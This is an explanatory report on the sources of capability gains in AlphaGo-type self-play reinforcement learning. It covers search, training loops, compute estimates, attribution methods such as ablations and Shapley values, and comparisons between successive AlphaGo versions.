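# Sources of capability gains in self-play reinforcement learning: training data, self-play volume and algorithms

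## How AlphaGo-type systems learn

In self-play reinforcement learning, a program learns by playing against current or earlier copies of itself. Reinforcement learning means learning from rewards, and in a board game the reward is the result. Programs learned checkers and backgammon this way decades ago, but the method became famous through Go, a game in which two players place black and white stones on a 19 × 19 grid and compete for territory. In October 2015, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui by five games to nil. In March 2016, a stronger version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues then presented AlphaGo Zero in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. It learned without human games and won 100 games to 0 against the version that had beaten Lee. *Mastering Chess and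 Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) introduced AlphaZero, which extended the method to chess and its Japanese relative shogi.

As these programs grew stronger, the human games they learned from, the number of games they played against themselves, and their algorithms and networks all changed. Any of these changes could explain a gain in strength, and so could computing power. Separating their effects requires knowing where each factor enters the training.

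### Networks, search and ratings

A Go position offers about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, so no computer can examine every continuation. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes two ways to shrink the problem. A program can consider fewer moves in each position, and it can stop before the end of the game and estimate who is winning. AlphaGo uses a separate neural network, a function with a very large number of weights that are adjusted in training, for each purpose. The policy network assigns a probability to each legal move in a position. The value network estimates the outcome from a position as a number between −1 (the player to move will lose) and +1 (that player will win).

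A policy network can play on its own by picking its most probable move, and a player of this kind goes by the name of raw network. AlphaGo-type programs play much better when they also look ahead, which they do by Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS). The program grows a tree whose branches are moves. For each move *a* in a position *s* it stores the prior probability P from the policy network, the number N of visits so far, and the average Q of all evaluations below that move. One descent through the tree is a simulation. At every step down, the program takes the move with the highest Q + U, where

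U(s, a) = c × P(s, a) × √(visits to all moves in s) / (1 + N(s, a))

and c sets how much the search explores. When the descent reaches a new position, the program evaluates it, adds it to the tree and updates N and Q along the path.

Suppose c = 1 and a position has had 100 visits. A move with a prior of 0.5 and 80 visits has a bonus U of 0.5 × 10 / 81, or about 0.06. A move with a prior of 0.05 and 4 visits has a bonus of 0.05 × 10 / 5, or 0.10. The next simulation will try the less-visited move unless its average value is at least 0.04 below the other move's. Simulations thus follow the policy network at first and increasingly follow the search's own results as visits accumulate. In a match, the program plays the move with the most visits.

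Researchers measure the strength of the result in Elo ratings, a scale that comes from chess. If players A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the expected score of A (its chance of winning, with a draw counted as half a win) is

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

For a lead of 200 points, the exponent is −0.5 and 10^−0.5 is about 0.32, so the expected score is 1/1.32, or 76%. The reverse conversion is 400 × log₁₀(E/(1 − E)), so a 90% score corresponds to a lead of 382 points. Both Go papers print the formula with "exp" and a constant of 1/400. If "exp" meant the natural exponential, a 200-point lead would give an expected score of only 62%. The papers' captions equate 200 points with 75% and 230 points with 79%, which fits the base-ten version.

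Elo ratings have limits that affect any comparison of causes. Only differences between ratings are meaningful, and only within the pool of players that produced them. A 100–0 result cannot be converted into a finite rating difference. Ratings also tend to be too high when they come from games between closely related programs, so Silver and colleagues added the matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol to their AlphaGo Zero tournament to avoid unrealistic ratings.

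### The 2016 pipeline

The AlphaGo that met Fan Hui went through three stages of training, and search came in only afterwards, when it played.

AlphaGo first learned to imitate strong human players. The DeepMind team used supervised learning to train a 13-layer policy network on 29.4 million positions from 160,000 games on the KGS Go Server. The network learned to give a high probability to the move the human had chosen. On held-out positions, it picked the human move 57.0% of the time, against 44.4% for the best earlier result from another group. Training took around three weeks on 50 graphics processors (GPUs). The team also trained a rollout policy, a simple pattern-matcher for playing games out quickly, on 8 million positions from another server. It predicted only 24.2% of human moves, but it took 2 microseconds per move, compared with 3 milliseconds for the policy network.

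Predicting what a human would play is a different aim from winning, so the second stage changed the aim. The team copied the imitation network and had the copy play against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself, without search. Each finished game yielded an outcome z of +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser, and the weights ρ of the network then moved in the direction

Δρ ∝ z × ∂ log p(a|s) / ∂ρ

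This policy-gradient update makes every move of the winner more probable and every move of the loser less probable. The signal is crude because a blunder in a won game gets the same reward as the decisive move, and the two can be distinguished only by averaging over many games. The stage took one day and used 10,000 batches of 128 games, or 1.28 million games. The new network won more than 80% of its games against the imitation network.

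The team trained the value network third. When they used complete human games, it memorised outcomes, because successive positions in a game differ by one stone but share the same result. Its error was 0.37 on unseen positions and 0.19 on the training set. To fix this, the team had the policy networks play over 30 million new games, again without search, and kept one position from each. In every game, the imitation network played up to a random point, one random move followed, and the policy-gradient network finished the game. With this data, the error was 0.234 on unseen positions and 0.226 on the training set.

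During play, MCTS scored each new position by averaging the value network's output and the result of one rollout to the end of the game. The team took the prior probabilities from the imitation network rather than the stronger policy-gradient network because the search worked better that way. Silver and colleagues presume this is because humans spread their choices over several promising moves, whereas reinforcement learning concentrates on a single best one. Self-play therefore improved AlphaGo's play only through the value network, and the team did not use the search results to train the networks.

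### The AlphaGo Zero loop

AlphaGo Zero uses search during training. A single network with weights θ returns both a vector of move probabilities p and a value v. The network starts from random weights, and its only inputs are the stones on the board, their recent history and the colour to play. Training repeats the following cycle.

1. In each position of a self-play game the program runs an MCTS of 1,600 simulations with the current best network. There are no rollouts, and v alone scores new positions. The visit counts yield a second set of move probabilities, π.
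2. The program draws its move from π and plays on until both sides pass, one side resigns or the game reaches 722 moves. The winner fixes z, which is +1 or −1 from the viewpoint of the player to move. (AlphaZero adds 0 for a draw.)
3. The program stores the position, π and z, and trains the network on positions that it samples from the most recent 500,000 games.
4. After every 1,000 training steps the new network plays 400 games against the current best one. If it wins more than 55% of them, it takes over the production of games.

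The network learns from the difference between its own move probabilities, p, and the search probabilities, π. Suppose the network gives a move a probability of 0.1, but the search finds that it leads to good positions and spends 960 of its 1,600 visits there. The search probability is then 0.6, and training moves the network's probability from 0.1 towards 0.6. The next search starts from this better estimate and can spend its simulations further down the tree. To keep the games varied, the program picks each of the first 30 moves at random, in proportion to the moves' visit counts. It also adds noise to the prior probabilities at the root so that the search may try any move.

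Training minimises a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network is:

l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared error of the value. If the network returned v = 0.6 and the player went on to win, the term is 0.16; if the player lost, it is 2.56. The second term is the cross-entropy between the two sets of move probabilities. It equals minus the sum over all moves of π(a) × log p(a), and it is smallest when p equals π. The third term is the sum of the squares of all the weights, multiplied by a small constant, c = 0.0001. This term keeps the weights small and discourages memorising.

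The policy term provides a far more detailed training signal than the 2016 policy gradient did. The policy gradient gave each move one bit of information, the result of the game, while the policy term gives each position a full distribution over moves, produced by 1,600 simulations. Silver and colleagues describe the search as a policy improvement operator because it usually chooses much stronger moves than the network that guides it. The essay *AlphaGo Zero* (2017) reduces the idea to two requirements: an algorithm that uses computation to produce better assessments, and a way to learn from those assessments.

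It is less obvious why the loop starts to improve from random weights, when the search averages over meaningless values. The essay offers a plausible but untested explanation. The only real information comes from the rules, which determine who has won. The value output learns first, perhaps only that having more stones on the board goes with winning. The search then favors moves that lead to such positions, and the move probabilities improve a step later. Plaat (2020), in *Learning to Play*, adds that self-play training progresses from easy to hard because the opponent is always about as good as the learner. He credits this progression for AlphaGo Zero's short training time, which was days rather than the weeks or months AlphaGo had needed. The comparison is weak evidence for this because the two programs also differed in network, learning targets and hardware.

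The loss does not depend on where the games come from. For comparison, DeepMind trained the same network design on the KGS games, setting π to 1 for the move the human played and to 0 for all others, and weighting the value term by only 0.01.

### Three sources of strength

This report defines the three sources of capability gains by their place in the training pipeline. Human training data are recorded human games or positions used to train a network before or instead of self-play. Self-play volume is the number of games a system generates in training and the amount of search it does for each move. An algorithmic change is any change to the learning rule, training targets, network architecture or search, other than adding data or compute.

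| Source | AlphaGo, 2016 | AlphaGo Zero, first run |
|---|---|---|
| Human training data | 29.4 million positions for the policy network, 8 million for the rollout policy | None |
| Self-play volume | 1.28 million policy-gradient games and over 30 million value-network games, no search | 4.9 million games, 1,600 simulations per move |
| Algorithm | Separate convolutional networks, policy gradient, search with rollouts at play time only | One residual network, search inside the training loop, no rollouts |

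In the 2016 program, the sources overlap. Self-play started from weights trained on human games, and the imitation network played the openings of the games used to train the value network. A better collection of human games would therefore have improved the self-play data too. The program also received hand-made input features, such as whether a move would succeed in a ladder, a common capturing sequence. These features encode human knowledge but are not recorded games, and under the definitions above they count as part of the algorithm.

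Some changes to the network fall on the border between compute and algorithms. A larger network of the same design is best counted as compute, since each evaluation takes more computation in training and in play. A new design, such as the residual network with its shortcuts between layers, is an algorithmic change. In the 2016 AlphaGo tests, a policy network with 256 filters per layer beat the standard one with 192 in 67% of games without search. With search, this fell to 55%, because each evaluation took 7.1 milliseconds instead of 4.8. Averaging the larger network's output over all eight rotations and reflections of the board raised its score without search to 69%, but each evaluation then took 55 milliseconds, and the program won only 5% of games with search.

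More simulations per move during training improve the targets π and so count as self-play volume, while more simulations during play are test-time compute and don't change the weights. Search during play can still make the system much stronger. AlphaGo Zero's final network had a rating of 3,055 without search and 5,185 with five seconds of search per move.

Faster hardware affects learning only indirectly, by producing more games per day of training. It also allows more simulations per second of play, and the resulting gain in strength will look like learning in any comparison that holds only time constant. In 2016, Silver and colleagues measured the effect of hardware on AlphaGo's playing strength with its networks held fixed and two seconds per move. The program had a rating of 2,181 on one GPU and 2,890 on eight. With no additional training, it gained 709 points, which corresponds to an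 expected score of about 98% against the one-GPU version.

### The cost of training

Nearly all the computation in an AlphaGo Zero run goes into playing the games, so a simple product gives the order of magnitude:

training cost ≈ games × moves per game × simulations per move × cost per network evaluation

It assumes one network evaluation per simulation, which *Zero performance*, a post on the Computer-go mailing list, also takes to be the rule in AlphaGo Zero. The AlphaGo Zero paper gives 4.9 million games and 1,600 simulations for the first run of three days, but no average game length. With an assumed 200 moves per game, the figure used in the post, the run needed

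4,900,000 × 200 × 1,600 ≈ 1.57 trillion evaluations.

The total would be 1.44 trillion if games averaged 184 moves, as in the 2016 human data, and 1.96 trillion if they averaged 250. The uncertainty about game length therefore changes the result by at most a quarter.

The size of the network determines how much compute one evaluation takes. Each of its 38 main layers applies 256 filters of 3 × 3 points to 256 input planes at all 361 points of the board. That makes 361 × 9 × 256 × 256, or about 213 million, multiply-adds per layer and 8.1 billion for the whole network. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* counts each multiply-add as two floating-point operations (FLOP), which gives 16 billion FLOP per evaluation and about 2.5 × 10²² FLOP for the run.

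The product leaves out the computation used to train the network and to play test games between new and old networks. The network learned from 700,000 batches of 2,048 positions. If learning from a position takes about three times as much computation as evaluating it, a common rule of thumb, training adds less than 0.5%. The 700 rounds of 400 test games add another 280,000 games, or about 6%.

The number of games is a poor measure of self-play computation unless the search behind each move is also counted. The 2016 pipeline played more than 31 million games, over six times AlphaGo Zero's 4.9 million. But it used only one network evaluation per move, so at 200 moves per game it needed about 6.3 billion evaluations, roughly 1/250 of AlphaGo Zero's total.

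The number of machines used is less certain. A search took about 0.4 seconds, so 980 million moves would take about 4,500 days on one machine, or three days on 1,500 machines. The essay *AlphaGo Zero*, which assumes 250 moves per game, estimates about 2,000 of Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) and reports that Aja Huang, one of AlphaGo's developers, confirmed the number. The AlphaGo Zero paper does not give it, and *Zero performance* could not determine how many chips worked on each self-play game. In its test on a consumer graphics card, 1,600 evaluations took 9.3 seconds. At that rate, one card would need nearly three centuries to play the 4.9 million games.

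## Ways to divide a gain among its causes

Suppose a new program is 500 Elo points stronger than its predecessor and differs from it in human training data, self-play volume and algorithm. Dividing the 500 points among the three requires a model of how they produce strength, or experiments that change them separately. Reinforcement learning theory offers a rough model.

### Self-play as approximate policy iteration

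A policy is a rule for choosing a move in every position, and policy iteration is a classic method for finding the best one. It alternates between policy evaluation, which estimates how well the current policy does from each position, and policy improvement, which builds a new policy that picks the move with the best estimate. For a single decision-maker with exact estimates, no round can make the policy worse. Silver and colleagues treat AlphaGo Zero's search as the improvement step and the results of games played with search as the evaluation. AlphaGo Zero only approximates policy iteration because its network learns from a limited sample of positions and cannot reproduce the search's choices exactly.

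Farahmand, Precup and colleagues (2014), in *Classification-based Approximate Policy Iteration*, proved a bound on how far such a procedure can fall short. In each of K rounds, numbered from 0 to K − 1, their algorithm draws n positions, estimates the value of every move, and trains a classifier to choose the best one. Mistakes that cost more carry more weight. In simplified form, the following holds with high probability:

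loss ≤ 2/(1 − γ) × [C × (12d + E(n) + c × max_k γ^(s(K−k−1)) × e_k^(1+ζ)) + γ^K × R]

The loss is the value the final policy gives up, on average, compared with optimal play. The discount factor γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less, R is the largest reward, c is a constant, and s can be any number from 0 to 1. The other terms correspond to things that researchers can change:

- d is the error that remains because the network cannot represent the improved policy. It depends on the architecture, and more games do not reduce it.
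- E(n) is the estimation error from learning on a finite sample. For policies of fixed complexity it falls roughly as log(n)/n, so going from one million positions to two million almost halves it.
- e_k is the largest error in the move values at the sampled positions in round k. It depends on the learning method and on the data behind the estimates. The exponent ζ is larger in problems where near-ties between moves are rare, and in those problems rough values are good enough.
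- C measures the mismatch between the sampled positions and the positions that good play leads to.
- γ^K × R is a remainder that shrinks with every further round of improvement.

More self-play games per round reduce the estimation error, and more rounds of self-play move the policy further from its starting point. The algorithm determines how much each round improves the policy and what error remains at the end. Human data supply a better starting policy and affect which positions the program sees first.

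In practice the rounds overlap. AlphaGo Zero played about 7,000 games between tests of a new network but trained on the most recent 500,000 games, so its training data at any time came from about 71 such intervals.

The bound also gives more weight to errors in later rounds. With γ = 0.9 and s = 1, a value error made ten rounds before the last has 0.9^10, or 35%, of the weight of the same error in the last round. Farahmand and colleagues conclude that a project with limited samples or computing time should spend more of them on later rounds. By the same reasoning, a head start from human games should matter less as self-play continues. This prediction is weak because the theorem assumes one decision-maker and independent positions drawn from the same distribution in every round. In self-play the positions change with the policy, so a network that starts from human games could keep visiting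 different positions from one that doesn't for a long time.

The theory carries over only partly to games between two opponents. *Value Function Approximation in Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2013) extends error bounds for single-agent problems to two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. But a simple form of policy iteration, which updates both players' policies together, can fail to converge in such games. *A New Policy Iteration Algorithm For Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Markov Games* (Winnicki and Srikant, 2023) proves that this method converges exponentially fast if the improvement step looks several moves ahead. In this theory, search can therefore make learning converge as well as speed it up.

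*Policy Mirror Descent with Lookahead* (2024) reports that a deeper search reduces the number of rounds needed but increases the computation in each round. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) puts the benefit at a factor of γ^H, where γ is the discount factor and H is the effective search depth. With γ = 0.9, a search five moves deep would reduce the error in the value estimates to 59% of its original size. Go, however, has no discounting, since a win after 300 moves counts as much as a win after 100. With γ = 1 the factor is always 1, which would mean that search brings no gain, but AlphaGo Zero gained more than 2,000 Elo points from it. Policy iteration helps identify the quantities that matter in self-play, but its formulas cannot predict Elo gains.

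### Why the sources are entangled

In ordinary supervised learning, researchers can change the algorithm without changing the dataset. In self-play the algorithm generates the dataset, so a better algorithm improves the data even when the number of games stays the same. A better search produces better move probabilities for the network to learn from. Stronger players also reach different positions and squander fewer winning ones, so a game's result more reliably indicates which player had the better position.

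The benefit of search can, in turn, depend on the number of games. According to *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023), search improves the policy as long as the value estimates it uses are accurate enough for that policy. Each game supplies many search targets but only one result, so value learning can lag behind policy learning and limit how much search improves the policy. More games would improve the value estimates, and an experimenter could credit the resulting gain either to the added games or to the search that used the better estimates.

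Two algorithms that search equally deep can also differ in how much they gain per round. *How to Combine Tree-Search Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) shows that a straightforward combination of deep lookahead with the usual way of updating values does not guarantee that the estimates move closer to the truth in each round. To fix this, it proposes reusing values that the search has already computed one move below the root.

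In a made-up example, perfect play is 1,000 points above the starting network. Algorithm A closes 10% of the remaining gap in each round, and algorithm B closes 20%. B leads by 100 points after one round, 269 after six and 5 after fifty. The gain attributed to the better algorithm therefore depends on when the two are compared.

Suppose a team moves from one round of A to six rounds of B and gains 638 points. If it counts the change of algorithm first, it attributes 100 points to the algorithm and 538 to the extra rounds. If it counts the extra rounds first, it attributes 369 points to them and 269 to the algorithm. Both calculations are correct. They differ because B's advantage over A is larger after six rounds (269 points) than after one (100 points), which is called an interaction.

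Researchers can rule out better games as the cause of a gain by training every network on the same games. Silver and colleagues did this in the AlphaGo Zero paper when they compared four network architectures, using self-play games that AlphaGo Zero had generated after 72 hours of training. The networks were either plain convolutional or residual, and they either separated or combined the policy and value outputs. Residual networks added over 600 Elo points, and combining the outputs added around another 600. Because the games were fixed, the experiment leaves out any further gain a better network would have made by generating better games in a full run of its own.

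### Four experimental designs

Let v(S) be the rating of a system with the set of components S. Two components A and B give four possible systems, with ratings v(∅) for the baseline, v(A), v(B) and v(AB).

An ablation removes one component from the complete system, so it measures v(AB) − v(B) for component A. Adding A to the baseline measures v(A) − v(∅). A factorial experiment runs all four systems and also yields the interaction:

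I = v(AB) − v(A) − v(B) + v(∅)

If I is zero, removing A lowers strength by exactly as much as adding it raises strength. If I is positive, the two components together add more than the sum of their separate gains. If I is negative, their effects partly overlap. The fourth design sets a target strength and compares how much compute two algorithms need to reach it.

| Design | Systems needed for k components | What it measures | What it cannot separate |
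|---|---|---|---|
| Removing one component | k + 1 | Loss from the complete system | A component's own effect from its fit with the rest |
| Adding one component | k + 1 | Gain over a baseline | A useless component from one that needs a missing partner |
| Factorial experiment | 2^k | All effects and interactions at the tested settings | Effects at other scales, unless scale is one of the factors |
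| Compute at equal strength | Two, each trained to several levels of compute | Factor by which the compute requirement falls | Several changes made at once |

Removing a component from the full system and adding it to the baseline can misstate its contribution in opposite directions. If two components are complete substitutes, removing either one leaves performance unchanged, so both look worthless, but adding either one to the baseline yields the full gain, so both look essential. If two components work only as a pair, removing either one eliminates the whole gain, while adding either one alone produces no gain.

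Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured such an interaction in language models, where this kind of experiment takes less compute than a full self-play run. They took a small Transformer, the type of network used in current language models, and replaced modern components with older ones. From the separate effects of four replacements, they expected the modern version to need 3.55 times less compute than the old one. When they reverted all four together, the difference was only a factor of 1.33. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it may run worse than in a Model T because the other parts do not suit it. The size of the discrepancy is uncertain because the factor of 1.33 comes from fitted scaling curves, while individual training curves give 2.7, which is much closer to the expected 3.55.

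A factorial experiment would reveal such effects, but the number of training runs grows quickly. Testing human data, self-play volume and algorithm at two levels each takes eight runs, and testing ten components this way would take 1,024. Most researchers therefore remove components one at a time instead, as David Wu did with KataGo, an open-source Go program.

Every design also requires deciding what to hold constant. If a team halves the number of simulations per move and keeps the number of games fixed, it saves compute and measures the effect of weaker search targets. If it instead keeps compute fixed, it can play about twice as many games and measure whether the additional games make up for the weaker targets. The reduced system may also need retuning, because settings chosen for the complete system may suit it badly and make the missing component look more valuable than it is. For this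 reason, Gundlach and colleagues tried several learning rates for each of their ablated models.

### A worked example: AlphaGo's search components

The 2016 AlphaGo paper contains enough results for a small factorial calculation. Silver and colleagues took parts out of the search and ran a tournament between the resulting programs, with 5 seconds per move on a machine with 48 processors (CPUs) and 8 GPUs. The experiment concerns parts of the search in a finished program. It does not vary human data, self-play volume or the training algorithm, so it illustrates only the method. These four programs all used rollouts:

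| | Without value network | With value network |
|---|---|---|
| Without policy network | 1,457 | 2,077 |
| With policy network | 2,416 | 2,890 |

The two networks together add 1,433 points to rollouts alone. If the policy network is added first, it adds 959 points (2,416 − 1,457), and the value network then adds 474. If the value network is added first, it adds 620 points, and the policy network then adds 813. The interaction is 2,890 − 2,416 − 2,077 + 1,457 = −146 points, so each network adds 146 fewer points when the other is already present.

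The Shapley value resolves the dependence on order by averaging. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 as a way to divide the winnings of a coalition among its members. For component i out of k components, the formula is

φ_i = Σ_S [|S|! × (k − |S| − 1)! / k!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of components that does not include i, and |S| is the number of components in the set. The weight in the first bracket is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the components in S come before i. With two components, both weights are 1/2:

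policy network: (959 + 813)/2 = 886
value network: (620 + 474)/2 = 547

The shares add up to 1,433, whereas the two ablation results add up to 1,287 and the two gains over the baseline add up to 1,579. The Shapley value assigns half of the interaction, −73 points, to each network. This is a convention for sharing credit, so the policy network would not necessarily add 886 points to any real program. Readers also cannot tell from the two shares alone that the networks interact.

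The shares also depend on which components enter the calculation. Without rollouts, the program had a rating of 1,655 with only the value network and 2,177 with both networks. The policy network therefore added 522 points, well below both of the figures that went into the average. Rollouts added 422 points to the program with only the value network and 713 to the program with both networks. A full calculation for all three components is not possible, because the program with only the policy network did no search and there was no program that had none of the three.

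The programs "without policy network" still had move probabilities from a simpler pattern-based policy, so the 959 points measure the advantage of a neural network over pattern matching. The full program used two GPUs for the policy network and six for the value network, while a program with only one network used all eight for it. This extra hardware may have hidden part of the loss from removing the other network. The policy network had also helped produce the value network's training games, and removing it from the search did not undo that contribution.

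The ratings are less certain than calculations to the nearest point suggest. Full AlphaGo won 95% of its games against the version without the value network, with a 95% confidence interval of 93% to 96%. That interval corresponds to a lead of about 449 to 552 points. This range is about 100 points wide, and it covers only one of the four differences involved, so an interaction of −146 points may be partly noise.

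One direct match also contradicts the ratings. The version with rollouts and the value network was rated 2,077, and the policy network playing without search was rated 1,517. That 560-point lead implies a win rate of 96%, but the searching version won only 52% of the games between them, with an interval of 35% to 67%. The Elo system assumes that one rating per player can predict the results of every pairing, and that assumption failed here. A different set of opponents could have produced different ratings and therefore different shares of the gain.

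How much credit search deserves for a program's strength depends on the networks it works with. *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that search during play is the main determinant of the quality of a program's moves and that training is secondary. AlphaGo Zero's large gain from search seems to support this. In the 2016 tournament, however, the policy network without search won 78% of its games against the program that searched with rollouts but had neither network.

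### From Elo to compute multipliers

Elo points are awkward for comparing an algorithmic change with an increase in compute. A compute multiplier puts both on the same scale. It needs a curve of strength against training compute. Suppose that over some range the rating R grows with the logarithm of compute C:

R = a + b × log₁₀ C

The slope b is the number of points gained from ten times as much compute. If an algorithmic change raises the rating by ΔR at the same compute, the old algorithm would need m times as much compute to catch up, where

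m = 10^(ΔR/b)

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured a slope of roughly 500 points per tenfold increase in compute for the board game Hex. Assuming a slope of 500, a gain of 150 points is worth a factor of 10^0.3, or about a doubling of compute. The result is sensitive to the slope. At 250 points per tenfold increase, the same gain would be worth a factor of 4, and at 1,000 points, only 1.4.

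*AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) explains that the straight line on a logarithmic axis is equivalent to a power law in Bradley–Terry strength, a measure in which the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds of winning. The odds grow by a factor of 10 for every 400 Elo points, so with a slope of 500 Elo points per tenfold increase in compute C, they grow as C^(500/400), or C^1.25. Doubling the compute multiplies the odds by about 2.4, which turns an even match into a 70% score.

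The conversion is valid only if the gain and the slope refer to the same kind of compute. Applying it to the policy network's 886 points in AlphaGo would give a meaningless multiplier of 59, because those points come from changing the search in a finished program, while the slope describes the gain from further training with the same search during play.

The multiplier can also change with scale. It stays constant if the two algorithms' curves are parallel but changes if their slopes differ. Suppose two algorithms are equally strong at some compute C₀, and the old one gains 500 points per tenfold compute while the new one gains 600. With 1,000 times C₀, the old algorithm gains 1,500 points. The new one needs only 10^2.5, or about 316, times C₀ to gain as much, so its multiplier is 1,000/316, or about 3.2. At ten times C₀, the same calculation gives about 1.5. A small test would therefore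 underestimate the new algorithm's advantage at larger scales, and at scales below C₀ it would look worse than the old one.

Gundlach and colleagues found both patterns in language models. They write the multiplier as a function f(C), where the new algorithm needs only C/f(C) compute to match the old one's performance at compute C. The multiplier between an LSTM, an older recurrent network, and a modern Transformer grew from 7.9 to 29 when they set a more demanding performance target. The four component changes since 2017 barely affected the slope. Multipliers at large scale remain uncertain because their largest Transformer had only 29 million parameters. They extrapolate a total algorithmic gain of 3,360-fold at 2023 levels of compute, but a 25% change in the gap between the two slopes can move this estimate as low as 485 or as high as 35,860.

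Playing strength in a game is limited by perfect play. In Jones's Hex experiments, each training run followed an S-shaped curve from random play to a plateau, and the slope of 500 applied only to the rising part of the overall curve. Near perfect play, an algorithm that halves the compute requirement still has a multiplier of 2 but adds almost no Elo. If the old algorithm levels off below the target strength, no amount of compute will get it there, and the multiplier is undefined.

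The measured gain also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts Transformers, in which only part of the network processes each piece of text. The efficiency of the series grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but stays at a constant factor of 2 relative to ordinary Transformers. A compute multiplier for a Go program likewise needs a named reference algorithm and a stated level of strength.

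## What changed between successive AlphaGo versions

DeepMind produced four versions of AlphaGo between 2015 and 2017. For the AlphaGo Zero paper, Silver and colleagues rated all four in one tournament with five seconds of thinking time per move. AlphaGo Fan had beaten Fan Hui, and AlphaGo Lee had beaten Lee Sedol. AlphaGo Master had won all 60 of its online games against top professionals, finishing in January 2017. The tournament used the version of AlphaGo Zero with a larger network and 40 days of training, not the version trained for three days that beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0.

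| | AlphaGo Fan | AlphaGo Lee | AlphaGo Master | AlphaGo Zero (40 days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elo rating | 3,144 | 3,739 | 4,858 | 5,185 |
| Human training data | 29.4 million positions for the policy network, 8 million for the rollout policy | Human games, amount not published | Human games for the starting weights, amount not published | None |
| Network inputs | Handcrafted features | Handcrafted features | Handcrafted features | Stones, recent history, colour to play |
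| Self-play method | Games between policy networks, no search | Fast games by the whole program, in several rounds | AlphaGo Zero's method | Search in every training game |
| Self-play games | 1.28 million and over 30 million | Not published | Not published | 29 million |
| Training time | About four weeks | Several months | Not published | About 40 days |
| Network | Separate policy and value networks, 192 filters per layer | Separate networks, 12 layers of 256 filters | One residual network, size not published | One residual network, 40 blocks of 256 filters |
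| Search in play | MCTS with rollouts | MCTS with rollouts | AlphaGo Zero's MCTS plus rollouts | MCTS without rollouts |
| Hardware in play | 176 GPUs | 48 TPUs | 4 TPUs | 4 TPUs |

AlphaGo's rating rose by 595 points from Fan to Lee, by 1,119 from Lee to Master and by 327 from Master to Zero. Several things changed at every step, and Master, which made the largest gain, is the least fully documented version.

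The ratings are approximate. Matches against humans connect the two older programs to a human scale, but Master's and Zero's ratings are based entirely on games between programs. Master's 1,119-point lead over AlphaGo Lee means that AlphaGo Lee would win about one game in 630, so a few upsets would change the figure considerably.

The step from AlphaGo Lee to Master was nearly twice as large as the step from AlphaGo Fan to Lee in Elo points, but reportedly no larger in handicap stones, the extra stones a weaker Go player can receive on the board before the game starts. Andy Okun, who covered a talk by David Silver in Wuzhen in May 2017, reports that Lee could give Fan three stones and that Master was three stones stronger than Lee. A stone may be worth more Elo points between stronger players, who waste less of an advantage. In the 2016 tournament of Silver and colleagues, four stones raised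 the rating of the commercial program Crazy Stone by 597 points, about 150 per stone, while the step from Lee to Master comes to 373 per stone. Silver warned that handicaps between programs do not convert directly into human ones. Professionals at the event suspected that AlphaGo lets opponents catch up by playing slowly when ahead, which would make the gaps in stones look too large.

### What extra hardware adds during play

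The four programs played on very different machines, so part of their rating differences could come from hardware. The best available check is the 2016 hardware test of Silver and colleagues, which went up to 280 GPUs with the same trained networks:

| GPUs | CPUs | Search threads | Elo rating | Gain per doubling of GPUs since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 40 | 2,181 | – |
| 2 | 48 | 40 | 2,738 | 557 |
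| 4 | 48 | 40 | 2,850 | 112 |
| 8 | 48 | 40 | 2,890 | 40 |
| 64 | 428 | 12 | 2,937 | 16 |
| 112 | 764 | 24 | 3,079 | 176 |
| 176 | 1,202 | 40 | 3,140 | 94 |
| 280 | 1,920 | 64 | 3,168 | 42 |

Adding a second GPU accounted for more than three-quarters of the 709-point rating gain from one GPU to eight. Going from 8 GPUs to 280 added only 278 points, or about 54 per doubling, even though the number of CPUs also rose fortyfold. Direct games between the 8-GPU and 280-GPU programs support the 278-point figure. The 280-GPU program won 81% of them, close to the 83% that the ratings predict.

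The gains do not shrink steadily, probably because the number of search threads (simulations that run in parallel) also varied. The 64-GPU program ran on several machines with only 12 threads, whereas the 8-GPU program had 40. On a single machine with 8 GPUs, going from 1 thread to 40 raised the rating from 2,203 to 2,890, almost as much as adding seven GPUs did. Sampling noise also plays a part. The 176-GPU program is rated 61 points above the 112-GPU program but won only 36% of their games, with a 95% confidence interval of 20% to 57%.

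AlphaGo Fan ran on 176 GPUs, which is on the flatter part of this curve, so adding more of the same machines would have helped only a little. Extra hardware would help a program running on a few chips much more, because the curve is much steeper there. However, the curve describes only one set of networks, and stronger networks could gain more or less from the same hardware.

### From AlphaGo Fan to AlphaGo Lee

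DeepMind changed at least four things in the five months between AlphaGo Fan's match and AlphaGo Lee's. The most interesting change was the source of the value network's training games. AlphaGo Fan's value network learned from games that policy networks played without search, while AlphaGo Lee's learned from the results of fast games that the whole program played against itself. The team repeated this process several times, using each improved value network to produce stronger games for the next round. Silver and colleagues call this process an initial step towards AlphaGo Zero's algorithm.

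The 2016 paper offers indirect evidence that training on games by stronger players helped. In AlphaGo, a value network trained on games by the policy-gradient network worked better than one trained on games by the weaker imitation network. The paper does not report how much better, and no experiment isolates the effect of the new games in AlphaGo Lee.

The networks also grew from 192 to 256 filters per layer, which raises the computation per layer by a factor of (256/192)², or 1.78. In the 2016 tests, the wider policy network rated 123 points higher than the standard one without search but only 35 points higher with search, because it took longer to evaluate positions. Faster chips would have reduced this delay, so the wider network probably added between 35 and 123 points. The value network grew as well, and DeepMind trained both networks for longer.

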